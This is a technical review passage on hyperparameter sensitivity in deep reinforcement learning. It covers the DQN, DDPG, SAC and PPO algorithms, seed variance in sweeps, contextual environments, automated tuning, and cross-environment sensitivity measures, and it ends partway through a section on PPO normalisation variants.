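# Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning and Automated Tuning for General Agents

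## What is tuned, and what counts as a general agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Deep RL does this with neural networks. Hyperparameters are values that the ordinary learning process does not learn, such as how far each update moves the network's weights, so someone has to choose them before or during training. One complete choice of hyperparameters is a configuration. A configuration that produces a good agent on one task often produces a useless one on another. This slows down anyone who applies RL to a new problem, and it complicates the hope that RL will lead to broadly capable agents. These difficulties motivate automated RL, in which an algorithm chooses the hyperparameters, other design decisions or even the whole learning rule.

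### How an agent learns

Whatever the agent interacts with, simulated or real, is its environment. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, give the standard description. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a single number, the reward. The return from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

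$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training usually uses the discounted sum of rewards, while published scores are usually the undiscounted total for an episode.

An agent's policy maps each state of the environment to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A value function predicts return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In deep RL, neural networks represent the policy, the value function or both.

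Unlike an image classifier, an RL agent also makes its own training data. After a bad update, the agent behaves worse, so it collects worse experience for the next update. In their survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason to expect the best hyperparameter values to shift during a single training run.

### Four algorithms and their hyperparameters

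Most of the research on tuning uses one of four algorithms.

DQN, the deep Q-network, learns an action-value function and picks the action with the highest estimated value, which limits it to tasks with a small set of discrete actions. It stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It computes its training targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, so that the targets don't change with every update.

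Lillicrap and colleagues introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which extends the use of the replay buffer and the target network to continuous actions such as motor torques. An actor network outputs an action, and a critic network estimates that action's value. Training pushes the actor towards actions with higher estimates.

SAC (soft actor-critic) also uses an actor, a critic and a replay buffer, but its policy is random by design. It maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, so that the agent keeps exploring.

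PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gathers a batch of experience with the current policy and makes several passes of updates over it, raising the probability of better-than-average actions. It then discards the batch, so it has no replay buffer. A clipping rule removes the incentive for large policy changes within one batch.

The learning rate sets the size of each step in the network's weights. Learning is slow if the rate is too small and can diverge if it is too large. The batch size is the number of recorded transitions used for each step. A larger batch makes the step's direction less noisy but takes more computation. The largest learning rate a task tolerates depends partly on the size of its rewards. The first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), used seven Atari games with very different scoring, so during training it replaced every positive reward with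 1 and every negative reward with −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games, but the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count. The common value of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer (2022), in *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational*, searched values from 0.8 to 0.999, a numerically narrow range that covers horizons from 5 to 1,000 steps.

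GAE lambda (the letters stand for generalised advantage estimation) governs how PPO estimates advantages from experience:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \quad\text{with}\quad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each δ compares what happened in one step with what the value function predicted. With λ = 0, the estimate is just the first δ, which has little noise but is affected by every error in the value function. With λ = 1, the terms add up to the actual discounted return minus V(s_t), which removes that source of error but adds noise from every later step. Between these values, raising λ reduces the error from the value function and increases the noise.

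The entropy coefficient sets the weight given to randomness in the policy relative to reward. In PPO, it is the weight on an optional bonus. In SAC, it is part of the objective and is usually called the temperature. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten leaves the best policy unchanged under an ordinary RL objective, but it changes SAC's best policy unless the temperature also rises tenfold. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) addressed this by automatically adjusting the temperature during training to hold the average entropy at a target value. They reported that this largely removed the need to tune SAC for each task. Versions with a fixed temperature also remain standard, according to OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, so "SAC" in a study may mean either version.

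The clip range ε belongs to PPO. If ρ is the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

so with ε = 0.2 there is nothing to gain from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tried three values on seven simulated robot tasks. They ran each task with three seeds, a seed being the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, a clip range of 0.1 averaged 0.76, 0.2 averaged 0.82 and 0.3 averaged 0.70. Without clipping the average was −0.39, but a single task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, dragged it below zero. An average over tasks can hide that sort of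 thing.

In DDPG and SAC, the target-network update rate τ sets how quickly the target network follows the main one. After each step, the new target weights are τ times the main network's weights plus (1 − τ) times the old target weights. A small τ keeps the targets steady but slow to reflect what the agent has just learned. DQN instead copies the whole network at intervals, every 10,000 steps in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015).

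There are more hyperparameters than these. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) counted 7 worth searching over for SAC, 9 for DQN and 11 for PPO, and noted that many papers tune two or three. Trying every combination of three values for each hyperparameter would take 2,187 training runs for SAC and 177,147 for PPO.

### One environment or a family of them

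The usual formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state, a reward function R and a distribution ρ over starting states. It describes one fixed environment. A contextual Markov decision process describes a family:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{M_c\}_{c \sim p_C}, \qquad M_c = (S, A, T_c, R_c, \rho_c)$$

Here c is the context, the set of factors that vary between versions of the environment, and p_C is the distribution it is drawn from. All versions share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may differ.

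Take Pendulum, a small benchmark in which the agent applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it up and balance it. Let gravity vary. The state is still the rod's angle and speed, and the action is still a torque u. But the rod's angular acceleration is

$$\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u$$

where θ is the angle from upright, l the length and m the mass. If g doubles, the pull of gravity doubles and the motor is no stronger, so the same torque at the same angle leads somewhere else. The context is visible if the agent receives the value of g as part of its input, and hidden if it does not. *CARL* (2021), a benchmark library that adds contexts to well-known environments, allows both.

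Whether an agent can see the context can matter a great deal in principle. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) give a toy example with three states, where the same action from the same state leads to a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in another. A policy that takes only the state as input must act the same way in both contexts, so it is suboptimal in at least one. They prove more generally that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy takes the context as an input. Sometimes the agent can infer the context from its observations, but Benjamins and colleagues do not think this can be relied on.

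### The tuning problem, stated twice

A tuner is an algorithm that searches for good hyperparameter values. There are two standard statements of what it is looking for. In algorithm configuration, the target is a single configuration h, chosen from a space H of possible ones:

$$h^* \in \arg\min_{h \in H}\ \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{I}}\big[\,c(A(i; h))\,\big]$$

A is the learning algorithm, i is an environment (or one version of an environment) from the distribution 𝓘, and c is a cost, for instance the negative of the trained agent's return. The goal is to find the configuration with the lowest expected cost over the environments of interest. In practice, the search stops when the tuning budget runs out, usually after a set number of full training runs, and the best configuration found by then is called the incumbent. The cost is noisy because even a good configuration sometimes fails outright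 with an unlucky seed.

A lot hangs on 𝓘. If it contains one environment, the formula asks for a specialist's configuration and nothing more.

Dynamic algorithm configuration drops the requirement that the values stay put. The target becomes a configuration policy ψ, a rule that sets the hyperparameters while training is under way:

$$\psi^* \in \arg\min_{\psi \in \Psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{I}}\big[\,c(A(i; \psi))\,\big], \qquad \psi: (t, s_t, i) \mapsto h_t$$

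This ψ is separate from the agent's own policy. Its input s_t describes the state of the training run at step t, not the state of the pendulum. *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2022) uses the learning rate to illustrate the difference between static and dynamic configuration. Static configuration sets a single rate, perhaps based on the size of the dataset, while dynamic configuration can lower or raise the rate during training in response to the elapsed time, the recent losses or how well successive gradients agree. Because a constant rule is one possible ψ, the best dynamic rule can never be worse than the best static one, but the search space is larger. The problem can also be framed as RL, with the run's condition as the state and the hyperparameters as the action, and *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary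 Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this framing.

A schedule, meaning a sequence of values over one run, is less than a configuration policy, but the literature does not separate the two quite consistently. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu place RL tuners such as population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, within the dynamic paradigm. Adriaensen and colleagues do not classify population-based training this way, because it carries no experience over from one run to the next. Their distinction is more useful for the question of generality, since a schedule that emerged from one run records what worked there, and whether it would work in another environment has to be tested separately.

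Automated RL covers more than hyperparameters. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training under a given design, and the outer loop changes the design and gets back a score. The design can be anything from one hyperparameter to the network architecture, the reward function or the entire algorithm. Their survey sorts the methods into seven classes.

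| Class | How it works | Values within a run | What it automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and grid search | Tests configurations drawn at random or from a fixed grid | Fixed | Hyperparameters, architecture, algorithm |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one | Fixed | Hyperparameters, architecture, algorithm |
| Evolutionary approaches | Keeps a population and breeds from its better members | Can change | Hyperparameters, architecture, algorithm |
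| Meta-gradients | Adjusts values by differentiating through the learning process | Can change | Hyperparameters |
| Black-box online tuning | Adjusts values during one run, without gradients | Can change | Hyperparameters |
| Learning algorithms | Searches for the learning rule itself | Fixed | Algorithm |
| Environment design | Alters the environments in which the agent trains | Can change | Environment |

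In one of the survey's main examples, Bayesian optimisation of the settings of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%. In another, two undergraduates with no background in RL used an automated tuner to build an RNA design method more than 1,000 times faster than the previous best. In both cases the tuner optimised for a single target, so neither result shows whether the outcome would carry over to a different target.

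### Three things "general" can mean

Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that RL researchers usually call a method general when one algorithm learns well on many environments in a benchmark suite. A stricter definition requires **one configuration that works on many tasks**. Lillicrap and colleagues did this with DDPG, using the same hyperparameters and network structure on more than 20 simulated physics tasks, but they trained a separate agent from scratch for each task.

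A different goal is to train **one policy that works in many contexts**, such as a pendulum controller that balances the rod under both the Moon's gravity and Earth's. Zero-shot generalisation is the agent's performance, without further training, in contexts that were not part of its training.

"General agent" can also refer to **one learning rule that trains new agents in new environments**. People have designed such rules by hand for decades. A typical example is Double DQN, a variant of DQN that changes how training targets are computed to reduce overestimated values. Meta-learning instead tries to derive the rule from the results of many training runs.

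An algorithm can learn every task in a family separately and still not produce one policy that works across the family. Benjamins and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the standard Pendulum, a task that deep RL has handled well for years, and then changed one physical property at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value. The agent coped with different starting angles and speeds but did poorly on many settings of gravity and rod length (some of the extreme settings may be beyond any agent). A second experiment is more direct evidence. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they trained a separate specialist for each of 64 pole lengths and also one agent on all 64, without telling it the length. Most lengths were manageable one at a time, yet the single agent completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists.

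Conversely, a policy that generalizes does not imply that its hyperparameters do. A policy that handles every gravity may have come from a long search for a configuration that suits this pendulum, and that search does not show whether the same values would train a walking robot. Even DDPG's shared configuration had limits. Lillicrap and colleagues had to change the exploration noise for a driving game, and some of the runs never learned to drive sensibly.

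*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* compared two learning rules, DQN and Double DQN, under one set of hyperparameters. Double DQN scored higher on Asterix (15,150 versus about 6,000) but lower on Asteroids (931 versus 1,629). So a rule that can run in every environment may not improve results in all of them. It may also need a different learning rate for each environment, and the agents it trains can be as narrow as the pendulum controller.

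The evidence comes from several kinds of study. A sweep varies hyperparameter values on chosen tasks and records the scores, so it shows how much the values matter on those tasks, but not why. A controlled experiment changes one factor, such as whether the context is visible, and holds the rest fixed, so it can identify causes. A tuner comparison ranks search methods for a given budget and configuration space. A large demonstration shows that something is possible, but usually does not separate the effect of computing power from that of other factors. A case report, written by the people who ran a project, can establish that a problem occurs but not how often.

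## Sweeps of hyperparameters on single tasks

The simplest sweep changes one hyperparameter and holds the rest fixed. Plotting the average score against the hyperparameter's value gives a sensitivity curve. Researchers have run such sweeps on deep RL algorithms since at least 2017, and most show that a badly chosen value can severely reduce an agent's score. The results are less consistent on how predictable the drop is, and much of this inconsistency comes from chance differences between seeds.

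### How to read a sensitivity curve

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, describes how to interpret a plot of score against hyperparameter value. A smooth hump (or a bowl, if lower scores are better) suggests that the range and spacing of the tested values were adequate. A sharp spike may mean that the algorithm works only in a narrow band, or that the experimenter tested too few values near the peak. If the best score is at one end of the range, a better value may lie outside it. A curve that stays flat over a wide range means that the hyperparameter needs little tuning.

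Every point on the curve is an average over seeds, and the scores being averaged are often far from bell-shaped. In one example from the guide, 1,000 DQN agents learned Mountain Car. The average return was about −425, but a typical agent scored about −450 and a minority scored about −250, so the average described neither group. On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. At that rate, ten runs will include no failures 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and five runs will include none 77% of the time. A sweep with five seeds will therefore usually make an unreliable value look safe. If one of the five runs does fail, the average drops, and the curve dips at a value that may be no worse than its neighbours. Averaging only the middle half of the runs, a common remedy for outliers, hides the failures. DQN on PuddleWorld needed about 30 runs for a good estimate of its average,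 and according to the guide, five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

Noise can also create sensitivity where there is none. Suppose that ten values of a hyperparameter have exactly the same effect and that the experimenter averages five seeds at each. If the noise is normally distributed, the best and worst of the ten averages will still differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single run. (The expected range of ten normal draws is 3.08 standard deviations, and averaging five seeds divides that by √5.) The winner's score has a related flaw, known as maximisation bias:

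$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_h \bar{G}_h\Big] \;\ge\; \max_h\, \mathbb{E}[G \mid h]$$

Here Ḡ_h is the average score measured for configuration h, and the right-hand side is the best true average. The top score in a sweep tends to be too high because luck probably contributed to it. Rerunning the winning configuration with new seeds gives a fairer estimate of its score, though another configuration may still be better.

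### The reproducibility studies

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, changed one setting at a time from a default, with five seeds each. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO scored 2,790 when its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300. The same change took TRPO, an older relative of PPO, from 2,674 to 2,980. With the larger network, PPO's updates were about 34 times as large in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two policies. Henderson and colleagues thought that PPO might need a different clip range or learning rate to compensate. If so, the score of 61 is weak evidence that large networks in general work badly with PPO.

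*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah that differed only in random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they had come from different algorithms. All the deep RL papers reviewed there had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, so some published improvements may have been luck.

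In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) worked on a much larger scale, training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to study over 50 design choices. Choices such as the learning rate and the batch size interact, so sweeping one with the other fixed can give misleading results. But when they drew every choice at random, hardly any agent learned, because almost every configuration contained at least one value that prevented learning. They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, drawing its choices at random and keeping the rest at good defaults. The learning rate varied in every group. For each value of a choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

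This measures how well a value can perform once the other hyperparameters have been retuned, which is a more lenient test than Henderson and colleagues' design. Some choices still mattered a lot. Initializing the policy network's last layer with much smaller weights improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. Rescaling the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. PPO was less sensitive to its clip range. Values of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five robots, although 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored each configuration by the median of three seeds, which keeps one lucky run from dominating the score but also hides a single failed run.

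### Three algorithms on seven tasks

In 2023, Eimer and colleagues swept hyperparameters on a wider range of tasks: two small physics problems (Pendulum and Acrobot), two grid mazes from the MiniGrid suite, and three robots (Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid) from the simulator Brax. They trained PPO on all seven, DQN on the three with discrete actions, and SAC on the four with continuous actions, using five seeds per hyperparameter value. For PPO, they tried ten learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.01, five entropy coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and ten clip ranges from 0 to 0.9.

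It is unclear exactly how many hyperparameters the paper swept. The main text gives 11 for PPO, 8 for DQN and 7 for SAC, but the appendix lists values for only three per algorithm. Those three lists contain 25 values in total for each algorithm, which with five seeds makes 125 runs, the number the paper gives per environment. The one-at-a-time sweeps may therefore have covered fewer hyperparameters than the main text suggests.

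The choice of hyperparameter values had large effects. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases, and median performance dropped by less than 20% in only 13. Even the clip range, which few people tune, could determine whether PPO succeeded or failed on Ant.

Both counts need careful interpretation. By the calculation above, a hyperparameter with no effect would often fail the one-standard-deviation test with ten values and five seeds. The worst value also depends on how wide a range the experimenter sweeps. With a clip range of 0, PPO gains nothing from making a good action more likely, so few practitioners would consider that value. For SAC's target-network update rate, the sweep ran from 0.1 to 1, while other researchers have searched from 0.0001 to 0.2. The counts are good evidence that wide ranges contain bad values, but weaker evidence of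 how much performance a sensible guess would lose.

Eimer and colleagues also used fANOVA, which divides the variation in performance among the hyperparameters. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task, but the dominant ones changed between tasks. For PPO, they were the learning rate on Acrobot, the clip range on Pendulum and GAE lambda on MiniGrid. Someone who learns on Acrobot to tune the learning rate and leave the clip range alone will therefore tune the wrong hyperparameter on Pendulum. These results are consistent with the finding that almost every hyperparameter matters, because one with a small share of the total variation can still ruin a run at its worst value.

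Eimer and colleagues found almost no complicated interactions between pairs of hyperparameters on Pendulum and Acrobot, and they recommend tuning as many as possible together. This finding is somewhat at odds with the interactions that worried Henderson and Andrychowicz, and with another observation in the same paper. Two automated tuners chose very different PPO configurations for Acrobot, with learning rates that differed by a factor of 50 and entropy coefficients of 0.21 and 0.01. Eimer and colleagues suggest that some of these values may not matter much on Acrobot, or that they may compensate for one another, as when more passes over each batch make up for a low learning rate. They did not run experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

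### Smooth averages and scattered seeds

Despite these large effects, the curves were mostly smooth. Scores declined gradually as a hyperparameter moved away from its best value, and the values ranked in roughly the expected order. Good configurations also tended to learn quickly, while bad ones deteriorated soon after training began.

Sensitivity and smoothness are different properties, and it helps to write the score of one run as

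$$Y(h, s) = \mu(h) + \varepsilon(h, s)$$

where μ(h) is the average score at value h over all possible seeds and ε is the luck of seed s. Sensitivity is how far μ falls between the best and worst values. Smoothness is whether μ changes only a little between neighbouring values. A long, even slope is both sensitive and smooth. Seed variance is the spread of ε, and it can be large whatever the shape of μ.

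A small sweep can establish that a hyperparameter matters and still fail to identify its best value. Suppose a hyperparameter has ten values whose true average scores fall in equal steps from 100 to 10, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20. With five seeds per value, the difference between two measured averages has a standard error of about 13. The gap of 90 between the best and worst values is then easy to detect, but the gap of 10 between neighbours is too small to detect reliably. The orderly shape of the curves that Eimer and colleagues measured also supports their case for sensitivity, since pure noise would have scattered the good and bad scores along the range.

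Eimer and colleagues' individual runs were much less orderly than the averages. Some seeds crashed, and some exceptional seeds of a mediocre configuration beat the best seeds of a configuration with a higher average. The spread across seeds was widest for middling configurations and narrower for the best and worst. Choosing a configuration based on one seed was therefore risky. On Acrobot, configurations that one tuner chose this way averaged a score of 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on new seeds, where lower is better. Eimer and colleagues concluded that seeds are probably a bigger obstacle to tuning than the shape of the curves.

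### A landscape that moves during training

These curves describe values that stay fixed throughout a run. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, asked whether the best values change during training. They mapped one hyperparameter landscape each for DQN on CartPole, SAC on Hopper and PPO on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot. A landscape extends the sensitivity curve to several hyperparameters at once, with the score plotted as height.

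For each pair, they drew 128 configurations of three hyperparameters, always including the learning rate and discount factor, and ran each with five seeds. They divided training into three phases (four for SAC). After each phase, they picked the policy whose configuration led to the best final results, and all 128 configurations started the next phase from that policy. Each map therefore shows which values work best from a common starting point.

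PPO had one region of high performance, and its location changed from one training phase to the next. For DQN, the discount factor mattered most in the last phase, with the best values near 0.984, a horizon of about 60 steps. SAC was steadier, and its best discount factors stayed above roughly 0.984 throughout. The range of learning rates that gave it nearly the best score had widened by the end of training.

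Mohan and colleagues take this as support for changing hyperparameters during training. The support is indirect because they did not compare a schedule with the best fixed configuration. With five seeds per configuration, a peak can also move somewhat by chance. Since each algorithm ran on a single task, SAC's steadiness could be due to the algorithm or to its task, Hopper.

They also tested whether the returns from each configuration clustered around one level or several. In the last phase, returns formed several clusters for 80% of PPO's configurations and 61% of SAC's. For DQN, the paper's text gives 49% and its table gives 60%. Only 8 to 16% of configurations clearly had a single cluster. When returns form several clusters, their average may describe an outcome that seldom occurs, as with DQN on Mountain Car.

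Mohan and colleagues concluded that RL landscapes are less benign than those of other machine learning, while Eimer and colleagues thought that general-purpose tuners should cope well. They differ partly because they measured different things. Smooth averages, which concern μ, can coexist with clustered returns, which concern ε. A more practical dispute is whether short trial runs can identify good configurations. Eimer and colleagues expected few problems because good configurations pulled ahead early, but Mohan and colleagues suspected that shifting peaks would mislead a tuner that relies on early results. Neither finding refutes the other, because the evidence for early ranking comes from configurations that stay fixed for the whole run, while the evidence for shifting peaks comes from configurations swapped in midway.

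Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger sweep for *ARLBench*, testing 256 configurations each of PPO, DQN and SAC with ten seeds per configuration on up to 21 environments. They varied 10 to 13 hyperparameters at once and published the data from more than 100,000 runs, which took 32,588 GPU hours.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Recent sweeps of online RL, in which the agent gathers its own experience, are mostly small checks in papers on other topics, and they broadly confirm the earlier findings. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for RL with safety constraints, started from defaults chosen for walking robots without such constraints. On the Point Push task, lowering the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three PPO-based methods from 25–34 to 81–82. The discount factor and GAE lambda mattered less. The sweeps varied one hyperparameter at a time and used three seeds, but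 a gain that large in all three methods is unlikely to be luck.

The clip range can also be nearly irrelevant. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) sweeps it from 0.01 to 100 on a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, and no value clearly beat the usual 0.2. The sweep was meant to check whether PPO's default was a fair baseline for a new algorithm, and on this task it was. The results in *CRAX* are a reason not to assume the same for other tasks.

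An algorithm can also be insensitive to its hyperparameters and still perform poorly. In a grid search on sequence-design tasks in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the average SAC run was fairly stable but poor. PPO was very sensitive, but its best runs on one of the tasks were strong. Someone with the budget to tune might reasonably prefer PPO on that task.

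Variation between random seeds still makes it hard to compare settings. *RE-SAC* (2026), which introduces a variant of SAC with an ensemble of critics, ran five seeds per setting in its sweeps. On Ant, several settings produced returns above 20,000 with some seeds and near zero with others. One setting averaged 2,621 with a standard deviation of 5,262. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), an application to clinical trials, five seeds at one learning rate selected the correct dose with probabilities from about 0.54 to 0.58. With that much variation, neither of the two learning rates being compared was clearly better.

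The largest recent sweep concerns offline learning, in which agents train on a fixed dataset. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms, some of which only imitate demonstrations, across 114 datasets. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm–dataset pairs. Among the top quarter of configurations, the choice of configuration mattered about as much as the seed. Online RL, where bad updates also lead to bad data, may well be noisier. Like Eimer and colleagues, Omi and colleagues found that a few hyperparameters had most of the effect, with most algorithms responding mainly to one to three. In continuous control, which ones mattered often depended on the dataset, while on Atari the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm.

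Sensitivity can change just as much when the algorithm stays the same and the task changes. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried 64 combinations of learning rate and one other hyperparameter on offline goal-reaching tasks. For each algorithm, they measured the share of combinations that achieved at least 90% of its best success rate. For contrastive RL, which learns to estimate how reachable a goal is, the share was 66% on a maze task and 8% on a cube-moving task. For GCIVL, which learns a value function over goals, it was 3% on the maze and 56% on the cube. A sweep on either task alone would have given the wrong idea of which algorithm is easier to tune. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with a numerical measure taken over many environments.

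## Measuring reliance on tuning across many tasks

A sensitivity curve covers one task. Someone with several tasks also needs to know how much score they give up by using one configuration for all of them. Jacob Adkins, Michael Bowling and Adam White measured this loss in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers have tested more directly whether a configuration that works in one environment also works in another. The losses are often large, but their size depends a lot on which environments and hyperparameter values researchers include.

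### The sensitivity measure

Scores from different environments need a common scale before anyone can average them. With well-chosen hyperparameters, PPO's average return during training is about 2,300 on the simulated robot HalfCheetah and about 33 on Swimmer, so HalfCheetah would swamp a plain average. Adkins and colleagues therefore rescale the scores within each environment:

$$\Gamma(\omega, e, h) = \frac{P_e(\omega, h) - L_e}{U_e - L_e}$$

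Here ω is the algorithm, e the environment and h the configuration. The performance P is the return averaged over all of training and many seeds, so it depends on learning speed as well as final skill. L and U are the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance in that environment across every algorithm and configuration in the study. Relative to these results, a normalised score of 0 is therefore poor and a score of 1 is very good, and the best few configurations score slightly above 1. Using percentiles instead of the lowest and highest scores prevents a single outlier from setting the scale.

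Hyperparameter sensitivity is then

$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_{h} \Gamma(\omega, e, h) \;-\; \max_{h} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(\omega, e, h)$$

where 𝓔 is the set of environments. To get the left-hand term, find the best configuration for each environment separately and average their scores. To get the right-hand term, average each configuration's scores over all the environments and take the highest average. The difference is what a user loses by not tuning for each environment.

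Suppose there are two environments, A and B, and three configurations:

| Configuration | Score in A | Score in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Best for each environment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Configuration 3 is the best compromise, although it wins in neither environment. The sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

This is a different property from the steepness of a sensitivity curve. An algorithm could fail at nine learning rates out of ten and still have a sensitivity of zero, if the tenth was the best choice in every environment. An algorithm that scores only 0.1 in every environment, whatever its configuration, also has a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity alone doesn't make an algorithm good. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the tuned score, the left-hand term of the formula. Subtracting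 sensitivity from the tuned score gives the score of the best fixed configuration. If a modification raises the tuned score by 0.05 and sensitivity by 0.08, it helps people who can tune for each environment but lowers the score by 0.03 for everyone who uses the best fixed configuration.

Noise tends to inflate the measure, so a study with few seeds will tend to overstate sensitivity. The maximisation bias that affects single-task sweeps raises both terms, but it raises the left-hand one more, because in the right-hand term, averaging over environments cancels some of the noise before the maximum is taken.

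### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity but take very different amounts of work to tune, if one needs a new learning rate for each environment and the other needs new values for a dozen interacting hyperparameters. The number of hyperparameters that might need tuning has grown. Adkins and colleagues count 3 in Q-learning as of 1989, 16 in DQN, and 25 in Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN. They count 24 in PPO, 22 in SAC, and 41 in DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. These totals leave out the network architecture but include minor items such as reward-clipping limits, so they are higher than Eimer and colleagues' counts of hyperparameters worth searching.

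Effective hyperparameter dimensionality is the number that really need attention. Start from h\*, the best fixed configuration. Let some hyperparameters take a different value in each environment and freeze the others at their values in h\*. The dimensionality is the smallest number of free hyperparameters with which the average score reaches 95% of the fully tuned score:

$$d(\omega) = \min_{\{h^e\}} \Big|\{\, i : h^e_i \neq h^*_i \text{ for some } e \,\}\Big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(\omega, e, h^e) \;\ge\; 0.95 \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(\omega, e, h)$$

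In the example with A and B, the fully tuned score is 0.95, so the threshold is about 0.90. If tuning only the learning rate for each environment raised the average from 0.70 to 0.91, the dimensionality would be 1, however many other hyperparameters the algorithm had. The 95% cutoff is a convention that users can change.

### Six ways of normalising PPO

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants that rescale some quantity during training. It was reasonable to expect rescaling to reduce the need for tuning, because suitable values for the learning rate and the entropy coefficient depend partly on the size of the rewards. The same values might work everywhere if every environment produced advantages of a similar size.

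Three of the variants rescale advantages, two rescale the agent's observations, and one compresses the targets from which the value function learns. Two of the six use the symlog function, which shrinks large numbers much more than small ones:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

Symlog turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9. When the value function learns compressed targets, the inverse of symlog converts its predictions back to the original scale. Symlog and percentile scaling come from DreamerV3, which was designed to handle many tasks with one configuration.

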